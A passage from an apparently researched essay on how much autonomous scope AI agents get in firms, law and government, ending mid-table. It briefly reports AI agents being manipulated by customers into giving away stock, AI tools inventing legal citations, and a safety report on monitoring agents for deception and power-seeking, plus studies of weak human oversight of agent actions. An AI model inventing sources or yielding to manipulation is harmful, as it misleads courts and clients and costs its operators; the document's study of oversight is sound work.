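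In the model, whoever does a task sees its local conditions, but an AI agent often doesn't. Without that information, it can only act on what is usually true, which a script would do just as well. Giving it more tasks wouldn't help, because broad jobs help only by using what the jobholder knows. A firm in this position would leave the adaptive work with a person and give the agent fixed routines, as the argument for narrow roles predicts.

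The same model leads to the opposite result for an agent that could observe the conditions of all ten tasks. A firm doesn't give one person all ten because that person would lose the benefits of specialising. An agent would probably lose much less, so the best arrangement would be to give it all ten.

### When headquarters can collect local knowledge

Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025) think AI will make much of this information available. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* starts from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among people on the spot, who often can't put it into words. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. All three put more effort into the business if they own assets they could fall back on if negotiations failed.

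Two numbers determine who should own the cafés. The coordination multiplier $\lambda$ measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together, perhaps with a shared bakery. The autonomy parameter $\alpha$ is the share of her effort's value that she would keep if she ran her café without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to be better when

$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

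If joint direction raises the value of effort by half, $\lambda$ is 1.5. Headquarters should then own the cafés if a manager alone could keep a tenth of the value, because $\lambda$ exceeds the threshold of 1.3. If she could keep half, the threshold is 2.5 and the condition doesn't settle who should own them. Stronger interdependence raises $\lambda$, so here it is a reason to centralise.

Local knowledge prevents this as long as only the manager has it, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that the managers should then own the cafés. But AI lets headquarters store and copy such knowledge. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but systems trained on Walmart's till data can now give headquarters the advantage. Once headquarters has the knowledge, the condition on $\lambda$ applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger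 firms, more concentrated industries and less discretion for local managers. They find the early evidence largely consistent with this, though much of it concerns older information technology.

The model is about who controls the cafés, and people could run headquarters. But no person can read the sales records of 500 cafés every night, and AI's capacity to process that much information is the paper's other reason for expecting centralisation. If an agent does the planning, its decisions will bind every café, and most roles would be narrow, with hundreds of workers, human or machine, following scripts. A bad order from the centre would reach all 500 cafés the same morning.

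Centralisation also has a drawback that grows over time. A manager who no longer owns her café has less reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, so headquarters may have less new knowledge to collect.

### Why an agent may lack authority

In Silicon Continent, Garicano describes a construction contract that sets a delivery date in March but doesn't cover what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day, so the site manager decides. Economists Oliver Hart and John Moore called this authority to decide what contracts leave open "residual decision rights". Garicano argues that AI can't hold such rights for three reasons, which Markus' Academy lists as tacit relational knowledge, liability and procedural fairness. Tacit knowledge includes the least a plumber would settle for, which, unlike customers' purchases, isn't recorded in any database.

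Relational knowledge matters because people withhold information from those they don't trust. A plumber who could come on Thursday may not say so, because he would lose his bargaining position. He may tell a manager he has worked with for years, because she will remember the favour and has a reputation to lose if she abuses his trust. Garicano takes from Kenneth Arrow the idea that nobody can simply buy this kind of trust.

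An agent might not need a plumber's trust to schedule him, since it could work out from his bookings that he is free on Thursday. He may also trust the construction company, whether a person or an agent speaks for it. One objection is that bookings don't show what terms he would accept, and that people who know an agent reads their records will keep important information out of them. This seems right for bargaining between firms, but less convincing inside a company whose staff already do most of their work in systems the employer can read.

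Liability matters because somebody has to bear the consequences of a bad decision. When a product launch failed at the loudspeaker maker Sonos, the chief executive lost his job and the company moved on. Nobody can sue an agent, and replacing one wouldn't reassure investors as much. But an injured customer would normally sue the company, which can pay. As Spinellis points out in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, managers delegate execution but not accountability, whether to humans or to agents. Garicano could answer that a company's bank balance is no substitute for a decision-maker who is afraid of losing her job. That fear affects a decision, though, only if she takes part in it. Liability explains why a firm needs a person to blame, but that person can take the blame for decisions she never looked at.

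Procedural fairness matters when people can't judge the outcome. If a company cuts its marketing budget to hire engineers, nobody can prove a year later that the other choice would have been worse. The marketing staff therefore judge the decision by whether anyone listened to them and whether the person who made it is accountable for it. Garicano thinks this is why organisations hold so many meetings.

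An agent could, however, hear everyone out at length and apply the same rule to all of them, which is more than many bosses do. Warehouse workers and drivers already take orders from software, but some may comply because they have no choice, without accepting the decisions. A head of engineering who thinks a decision is illegitimate can stall, or resign and take her team with her. If concerns about fairness limit what agents may decide, those limits will probably protect senior staff first and easily replaced workers last.

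A reader of Silicon Continent objects that the arguments about bundles and authority hold only if the technology doesn't improve. Garicano's claim is about institutions, so better models don't refute it. Asked whether AI could acquire the necessary standing, he answers "In principle, yes", but notes that company registries, professional licensing and courts took centuries to build. A firm doesn't have to wait for AI equivalents of these institutions, because it can sign the contracts and employ the staff in its own name and let the agent choose the terms.

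### Authority that comes from knowing more

Economists who study knowledge hierarchies treat a manager as someone who can answer questions that her subordinates can't. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) adds AI to an economy organised this way, building on a model that Garicano published in 2000. Less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable people, who specialise in solving them. The paper models AI as an algorithm that uses computing power to imitate a human with a given amount of knowledge, so firms can place it below people or above them.

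Ide and Talamàs (2025) distinguish autonomous AI, which can do the work itself, from non-autonomous AI, which can only help a person do it. The effects of autonomous AI depend on how capable it is.

| | Basic autonomous AI | Advanced autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where people move | Into solving problems, above the AI | Into routine work, with AI above them |
| What happens to firms | Smaller, less productive, less decentralised | Larger, more productive, more decentralised |

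Total output is higher with autonomous AI than with non-autonomous AI, but autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while non-autonomous AI benefits the least knowledgeable most. A government that kept AI in assisting roles would therefore help the least knowledgeable at the expense of output, and a firm that chose to do so would give up some of its own output.

In a hypothetical example, a human expert supervises AI agents that each handle 100 customer cases a day and pass on those they can't solve. Each of these takes her 15 minutes, so she can take 32 in an eight-hour day. If the agents pass on one case in ten, she can supervise three agents and sees a tenth of their work. If they pass on one in a hundred, she can supervise 32 agents and is about as busy, but sees only 32 of their 3,200 cases. Either way, she sees only the cases that the agents recognised as hard, so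 mistakes they don't notice never reach her.

AI can also let each manager supervise more people by taking over coordination. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models this effect, and the pay gap between managers and workers widens in every version it simulates.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, harder problems go to whoever knows more, nobody hides information, and nobody has to be held responsible for mistakes. The model is therefore a reasonable guide to who will in effect make decisions, but a poor one to who will sign for them. For example, if a nurse can't judge an AI's diagnosis, the AI in effect makes the decision even if the nurse signs for it.

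### Agents in charge of a shop

A few organisations have put an agent in charge of a real business. Most of the well-documented trials involve Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up in San Francisco.

| Trial | Agent and set-up | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Shop in Anthropic's office, 2025, about a month | Claude Sonnet 3.7, working alone | Lost money |
| The same shop later in 2025, with sites in New York and London | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, under an AI "CEO" | Profitable, with few loss-making weeks |
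| Andon Market, San Francisco, from April 2026 | Luna, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with $100,000, a company card and a three-year lease | No profit by August |
| Andon Café, Stockholm, from April 2026 | Mona, on Google's Gemini, with about $21,000 | $5,700 in sales by May, with under $5,000 of the budget left |

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent called Claudius ran a small automated store for the company's employees, who ordered over Slack. The Decoder reports that customers talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value. For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius an AI manager, Seymour Cash, and new tools, including payment links that let it collect the money before ordering. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, though The Decoder reports that Cash struggled with authority, even over another agent.

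Luna and Mona received much wider scope. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna designed the shop's brand, picked the stock, set prices and hours, commissioned a muralist and hired staff. Mona turned the café's lease into a list of tasks and arranged electricity, internet and permits for outdoor seating. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, it also charged a customer $952 for 300 free-coffee codes to give away, and a start-up $317 to name a pastry after it for three months. The café took in over $4,000 in its first 14 days.

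The success didn't last. Mona's early losses were partly normal, because much of the money it had spent by May went on one-time set-up costs (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). But in November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays an account of a September visit to Luna's shop that found no customers and fast-growing losses.

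### Interdependence or weak ability

Many of the failures came from poor memory. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) lists 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits among Mona's orders. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Mona forgets orders that drop out of it. This is a weakness of ability, but it does more harm when tasks are interdependent. A forgetful agent could still check a pile of invoices for missing dates, but this week's order depends on last week's.

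Mona's egg order is closer to what Dessein and Santos had in mind. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona, the AI agent, ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas explained the problem, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. A barista who also did the ordering would not have made the mistake. Mona lacked local information and didn't understand enough of it when the baristas provided some.

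Claudius sold tungsten cubes at a loss because it gave in to people who wanted a bargain, not because of memory or interdependence. Andon Labs also set up a vending machine business for the Wall Street Journal, which went bankrupt after reporters manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock.

The reports do not suggest that the agents did well at separable tasks and badly at connected ones, as we would expect if interdependence were the main obstacle. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* credits Luna with recruiting staff but mentions trouble with their schedules, which are among the easier tasks to separate. Mona negotiated with customers but missed the deadline for ordering bread. Recruiting staff is easier than choosing them well, though, and one worker at Luna's shop came late to 17 of 23 shifts.

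The Anthropic shop is also evidence against interdependence as the main cause. It went from losses to profit within the year, although running it involved much the same dependent tasks in both phases. Anthropic changed the models, tools and hierarchy together, so the improvement can't be credited to better models alone. None of the trials included a comparable shop with a human manager, and many new cafés run by people lose money. The profit figures are therefore weaker evidence than the specific mistakes, most of which suggest weak ability, though interdependence made some of them worse.

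The trials tested authority much less than the phrase "AI boss" implies. People were involved at each stage when Luna dismissed the late worker, although Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the businesses as having no human decision-makers. Luna had written an attendance policy, lost track of it, and spent months issuing warnings and arranging training. Andon Labs' staff then told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended letting the worker go, and the staff reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

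Andon Labs legally employs everyone in the shop, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. This shows how easily a company can let an agent act in its name. The lab kept the final decision on dismissals but left the stock, the prices and the company card to Luna, an agent that couldn't reliably remember its own rules. Andon Labs runs these businesses to find out what goes wrong, so an ordinary retailer might have been more careful. The lab's staff can also watch closely because the operation is small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers monitoring for deception, power-seeking and scams, describes a network of seven vending machines with total sales of just over $14,000.

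## Law, government and responsibility

Andon Labs chose to have its staff make the final decision to dismiss a worker, but lawyers and officials often have no choice about leaving such decisions to a person. In American federal courts, a company can sue only through a lawyer, who must sign every brief, and European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions about people.

Tasks can depend on one another for technical reasons, or because a rule makes one named person answer for them all. An agent that never made mistakes and had access to the whole case file could handle any amount of technical dependence, but it still couldn't sign the brief. If the legislature dropped the signature requirement, an ordinary agent could file a two-line request for more time, which depends on almost nothing else in the case, but it would be no better at negotiating a settlement.

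A rule can also make independent tasks depend on one another. The 30 citations in a brief are separate pieces of work, and a mistake in one does not affect the others. But one signature covers all of them, and a court may throw out the whole brief over a single invented case, which makes the brief a form of O-ring production, where one failed task can ruin the whole product. If an AI invents one citation in a hundred, only 74 percent of such briefs will have no invented citations.

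### One lawsuit from intake to filing

Suppose a supplier wants to sue a customer in an American federal court over a broken contract. The table shows how the case moves through the supplier's law firm.

| Step | What it depends on | What an agent could do alone | What a lawyer must answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The firm's other clients | Search for conflicts of interest | Declining the case if there is a conflict |
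| Advice on whether to sue | The facts, the law, the client's finances and wish to keep the customer | Very little | The advice |
| Document review | A shared definition of what is relevant | Nearly all of it | A signed response to the other side's request |
| Legal research | The facts, and which arguments the client will make | Finding candidate cases | Nothing until the brief |
| First draft | All of the above | Most of it | Nothing until the brief |
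| Final brief and filing | The draft and the research | Formatting and sending | Every statement in the brief |

The tasks that depend most on other work (second column) are not always the ones that carry a duty of their own (fourth column). A first draft depends on nearly everything before it but carries no such duty, while a conflict check carries one and needs little more than a list of names. An agent that only prepares material can therefore take on some of the most interdependent work in the case.

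Document review is the easiest step to split off because the relevance of one email rarely depends on another. American judges have accepted software for this since 2012, and lawyers can check it by sampling. Suppose the software sorts a million emails and rejects 500,000. If a lawyer reads 1,500 of the rejected emails at random and finds none relevant, she can be 95 percent confident that the software missed fewer than about 1,000. This gives her an honest basis for signing even though she has read almost none of the emails.

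A lawyer can't check only a sample of the citations in a brief, because one bad citation is enough to get her into trouble. Confirming that 30 cases exist takes about an hour at two minutes each, and confirming that each supports the point the brief makes takes perhaps five hours. In the clerk's accounting work, a wrong amount showed up at the end as totals that didn't match, but a brief has no comparable check, and an invented case reads just as well as a real one.

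Specialised tools reduce the problem but don't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found legal research products gave invented or wrong answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. Those products are more than two years old, but lawyers using newer ones still get caught with errors. In *United States v. Farris*, which a federal appeals court decided in April 2026, counsel had used an AI research assistant from Westlaw, one of the two main legal publishers.

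### What judges do about invented cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, according to an analysis by Vaquill, a legal data company. Of the 1,492 American cases, 885 involve people representing themselves, who don't have a lawyer's duties. American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

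Judges hold the signer responsible whatever tool produced the error, and they are hardest on lawyers who try to hide it.

| Case | What the lawyers did after filing | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, 2023 | Made misleading statements to the court | $5,000 |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, 2025–26 | Deleted the invented cases but kept the legal claims that rested on them | $110,204 in penalties and fees |
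| *Fletcher v. Experian*, 2026 | Were slow to accept responsibility | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, 2026 | Filed a correction that did not disclose the use of AI | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |

Clients also suffer when their lawyers file false citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* (2026) reports that a New York judge ended a case over one lawyer's invented citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had found them.

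Some lawyers still don't check, despite their duty to do so. One reason may be that the penalties are small. Vaquill calculates a median penalty of $3,000 among American lawyers' cases with a dollar figure. A lawyer who bills $300 an hour and skips the five hours of reading saves $1,500 of her time, so skipping would pay financially unless the court caught her at least half the time. But lawyers also risk professional sanctions, which Vaquill counts in 116 of the 587 cases involving lawyers, and publicity, which can drive away more clients than the fine does.

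Another reason is that many lawyers have no colleague to read their work. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025) examined 114 American cases and found that 90 percent of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half had only one. Small firms are also the most common kind, so this doesn't prove that their lawyers are less careful.

The lawyer who signs a brief may also have had little part in preparing it. In *Mata*, Steven Schwartz did the research with ChatGPT but couldn't practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without looking up the cases. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Delaware. The local lawyer said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken the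 rules of professional conduct but fined only the other two.

Judges are supposed to be the last check, but some have also missed invented cases. Charlotin's entry for *Payne v. State*, a murder case in Georgia, lists both a prosecutor and a judge as the source of invented or misdescribed authorities. In May 2026 the state's supreme court vacated the trial court's order and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on four cases and a piece of scholarship that don't exist.

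This evidence doesn't show how often lawyers sign carelessly. The database contains only failures that a judge noticed, and nobody knows how many lawyers checked an AI's draft properly and filed a sound brief. It does show that some lawyers file AI drafts without any review, even under the strictest form of personal professional responsibility, with their licence at stake.

### When legal work last became easier to divide

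Partners in a typical American law firm direct associates, who are salaried junior lawyers, and answer for their work, as they did long before AI. Garicano and Hubbard's *Earnings Inequality and Coordination Costs* uses confidential census data on law offices to study how this arrangement changed between 1977 and 1992. In their model, a firm's output is skill multiplied by time, so a partner with associates applies her skill to their hours as well as her own, though coordinating them reduces the gain.

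Those costs fell steadily over the period. By 1992, hiring a first associate multiplied the value of a partner's skill by about 30 percent more than it had in 1977. The reorganisation that followed accounts for about two thirds of the growth in inequality among the best-paid lawyers, but much less of the gap between them and everyone else.

The partner remained responsible for the work throughout those 15 years, yet she could profitably put her name to more of other people's work. A signature rule determines who answers for the work, but not how much of it she reads. Suppose a partner spends 1,000 hours a year supervising four associates who each work 2,000 hours. She has seven and a half minutes for every hour of their work. If agents produce ten times as much and her hours stay the same, she has 45 seconds for the same amount of work.

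That comparison is too favourable to the agents, because associates do much of the checking themselves. An associate could lose her own licence and hopes to become a partner, so she has reasons to catch her mistakes before the partner sees them. A firm that replaces her with an agent loses that first check, and the partner has to make up for it in those 45 seconds.

### A law firm that runs on AI

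Regulators can limit an agent's scope more directly than a signature rule does. In 2025 the SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law as the first purely AI-based law firm. Garfield helps small and medium-sized businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court, from the first letter up to trial. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm* reports that it handles debts of up to £10,000.

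The regulator took eight months to approve Garfield, according to the Law Gazette. The system can't propose case law, because the regulator considers the risk of invented cases too high. It takes a step only when the client has approved it. Named solicitors are responsible for all its output and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. Garfield also says it won't advise on the merits of a case, Legal Era reports.

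The firm's licence is far wider than this. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists probate work, the conduct of litigation and speaking in court among its permitted activities, and names its co-founder Philip Young as head of legal practice. It is the conditions on the AI system that make its role narrow. They could also outlast the weakness that prompted them. An agent that looked up every case in an official database might be safer with citations than a tired solicitor, and the ban would still apply until the regulator lifted it. In this respect responsibility rules do what the argument for narrow roles predicts, and they do it whether or not debt collection is made of interdependent tasks. (Most of it isn't.)

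The check at each step is less reassuring because the client makes it. A plumber knows whether a customer has paid his invoice, so he can correct the facts in a letter, but he probably can't tell whether it claims the right rate of interest, which is why he wanted a law firm. A solicitor could tell, but a £2 fee pays for only 36 seconds of a solicitor who charges £200 an hour. The SRA said it would require greater oversight of claims in the launch phase. After that, the named solicitors may be responsible for thousands of letters that none of them has read.

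### Rules on human involvement in public decisions

One of Europe's two main rules requiring a human in decisions about people is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions made with the person's explicit consent, decisions that a contract makes necessary, and decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for governments, because a parliament can permit fully automated decisions by passing a law. Germany has done so since 2017 for administrative decisions that involve no discretion.

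The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since an official could simply click to confirm whatever the machine produced. Europe's data protection authorities have tried to close it with guidelines that require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and that exclude token gestures. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

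Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

Article 14 isn't binding yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment published on 24 July 2026 postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

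| Rule | Where it applies | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions about people with legal or similar effects | 25 May 2018 | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

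Some systems will stay outside Article 14 even then. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) lists the exemptions, which include AI that does preparatory work for a task a human later reviews. The exemption is supposed to cover only systems that don't materially influence the outcome, but the provider makes the first judgement on that. A ministry whose officials approve everything could therefore argue that their review makes the software low-risk, and so escape the rule that would have required the review to be effective.

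### Governments that automated anyway

Interdependence and public responsibility have not been enough to keep machines out of official decisions. Governments have automated even welfare benefits, where entitlement depends on income, hours, household and dates, and a mistake in one can undo years of payments. Two of the best-known failures of automation happened in welfare systems, and neither required advanced AI.

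Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. Unemployment benefit in Australia depends on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual totals. The welfare agency's software spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and compared it with what the person had declared. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses the job, then claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully declaring no income. Her annual total is A$13,000, so the software calculates that she earned A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She gets a letter asking her to explain the difference.

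Officials had previously used averages as leads to follow up, often by asking employers for records. The scheme dropped most of that work and left recipients to find payslips that could be years old. The tasks still depended on each other as much as before, but the government stopped paying anyone to manage that dependence, and people who couldn't produce the evidence owed the money.

The scheme claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people, and in 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful. In its 2023 report, a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Many people had responsibility for it, including ministers, department heads and the government lawyers who had warned in 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law.

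From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and officials reviewed the ones with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in 2021 that whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen affected the score, and that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or made them repay whole years of benefits over small errors, and the government resigned over the childcare benefits affair in January 2021.

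Software was only part of the cause. People made the rule that a small error could cost a family the entire allowance, and the highest administrative court upheld it until 2019. Brojka writes that authorities in the Netherlands and elsewhere were able to establish how their systems had reached discriminatory results, explain this to citizens and remove them. In the Netherlands, this happened only after years of work by parents, lawyers, journalists and members of parliament, although official reviewers had been in place throughout.

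### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. The Journal reported his promise that Diella would make all decisions on public tenders and that the tenders would be completely free of corruption. If he had kept that promise, Diella would have held more formal authority than any other AI in government.

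Diella's actual scope has stayed much smaller. The Tirana Times reports that the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for Diella, so a person answers for it just as a solicitor answers for Garfield. The procurement law, as amended in 2024, lets AI help with four tasks: drafting requests for proposals, running purchasing systems and electronic auctions, freezing or unfreezing tenders after complaints, and monitoring contracts. Brojka concludes that the announcement was close to public relations, and understands that the government will buy a different AI system for procurement. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (August 2026) found that the government still hadn't fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. By then prosecutors had accused senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging other contracts.

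Rama has since said, in a speech reprinted in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, that the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. He said Diella would supervise the drafting of specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, and would collect information on each bidder from more than 40 public registers, but humans would still make the decisions.

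That is a considerable retreat from the promise of 2025, but the last sentence may offer limited protection. Whoever writes the specifications and scores the bids often decides who wins, so Diella might have most of the real authority even if an official formally signs the award. Freezing tenders, one of the four uses already in the law, may also matter more than it seems, because a mistaken freeze can hold up a hospital's supplies before any official has made a decision.

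### How often reviewers change the result

A few public bodies have disclosed how often their reviewers overrule software. From 2014 Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could receive. Staff could change the result, but Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights organisation, reported that they did so in fewer than 1 percent of cases. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the danger to victims of domestic violence. Officers can raise its rating, but an external audit by Eticas found that they kept the automatic rating 95 percent of the time.

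A low rate of changes could mean that reviewers were careless or that the software was usually right, so it has to be compared with the software's error rate. If the Polish system had put one person in ten in the wrong group, staff who changed one result in a hundred would have corrected at most a tenth of its mistakes. Nobody knows what its real error rate was, which is a reason to doubt that the review achieved much.

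The best evidence on the other side comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical fault showed them some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were more likely to override the recommendation when the score was wrong than when it was right, although doing so could require a supervisor's approval. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they also had information from the call and the family's records, and could notice when a score didn't fit.

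The Dutch officials had a score with no reasons, and LoDuca had a finished brief from a colleague he trusted. None of them had done the work that might have raised a doubt, and neither had the person in Garicano's example who receives a 20-hour analysis after half an hour. A legal duty to review doesn't give reviewers the independent knowledge that comes from doing the work. It may also make the lack of that knowledge harder to notice, since the file will contain a signature whether or not the reviewer had it.

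Responsibility rules limit an agent's scope most reliably when they forbid a particular step, as the SRA did with case law, or delay an irreversible action until someone has had time to object. They are much weaker when they only make a named person responsible for the result. To find out whether its reviewers check results or only sign them off, an office could insert cases with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to scans of ordinary suitcases. Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 requires such a test.

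## How much scope agents are given in practice

Where no rule requires a human signature, employers and users mostly decide how much an agent may do unchecked. The most detailed records of their decisions come from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude through two channels. Anthropic can follow sessions from start to finish in Claude Code, its coding agent, but nearly all of that work is programming. It sees much more varied work through its API, which lets other businesses build Claude into their own products, but only as separate tool calls, each a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email.

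### How long agents run before they stop

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, exceeded by only one turn in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell to about 42 minutes, perhaps because the number of users doubled and because people came back from the holidays to more tightly defined work.

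Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, and calls the gap a deployment overhang. Its best evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly. If the models' ability had set the limit, the length of turns should have jumped with each release.

The other evidence is weaker. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times a person stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Anthropic released better models in those months, so rising ability could explain both changes. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a person nearly five hours. As Anthropic points out, an agent might finish the same task in well under one hour. Few employers would also let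 an agent work unchecked on tasks it fails half the time.

The reasons turns end are more informative about interdependence. Claude classified 500,000 of its own stops and 500,000 interruptions by users. The agent stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent), but in 12 percent of cases it needed a password or some other access, and in 11 percent it sought approval. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent). In many of these cases, the agent needed something that a person knew or controlled, which Barres and colleagues would call organisational difficulty. Such dependence shortens an agent's runs but needn't narrow its role, since a person can often answer the question and let the agent continue.

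### What approval is worth

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers. Anthropic takes this to mean that people stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. That is probably true of some users, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Users who trusted the agent from the beginning may also have been more likely to reach 750 sessions.

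Approving each step was a weak check on agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97 percent of requests to approve an action, and that 25 percent of interactive sessions start with these requests switched off. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, so they do use their judgement when a decision calls for it.

Anthropic then ran much the same test that airports use on baggage screeners. It hired 1,053 people for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their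 own projects, and Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its product, but these caveats seem too small to explain the gap between the testers and the classifier.

In August, Anthropic made the classifier the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most other Claude apps. The classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems, and allows the rest. If autonomous scope means what an agent may do without a human check, the change increased these agents' scope, although they may now do less damage.

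On the API, human involvement is lower where the work is harder. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87 percent of tool calls for the simplest goals, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step of a long job is impractical, and the people who set such jobs may be more experienced. In a sample of 998,481 calls:

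- software engineering accounted for nearly 50 percent, and no other field for more than a few percent;
- 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions;
- 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way;
- 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible.

Claude made these classifications and tended to label actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the figures for oversight are upper limits. The last figure is a share of individual actions, so the share of requests that include an irreversible action can be higher. An agent that takes ten actions per request would take an irreversible one about once every twelve requests, if such actions were evenly spread.

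Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions (what to build and when it is finished) but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Claude took about 16 actions per request when it made most of the planning decisions, compared with eight when the user made most of the execution decisions. A request from an expert in the subject led to about 12 actions, and one from a novice led to about five. These figures exclude sessions that run from a script with nobody present, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity, so they miss the agents that people supervise least.

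### Several agents to each person

OpenAI has published similar data on Codex, its agent for coding and other office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares three groups of users in the weeks up to 11 June.

| | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
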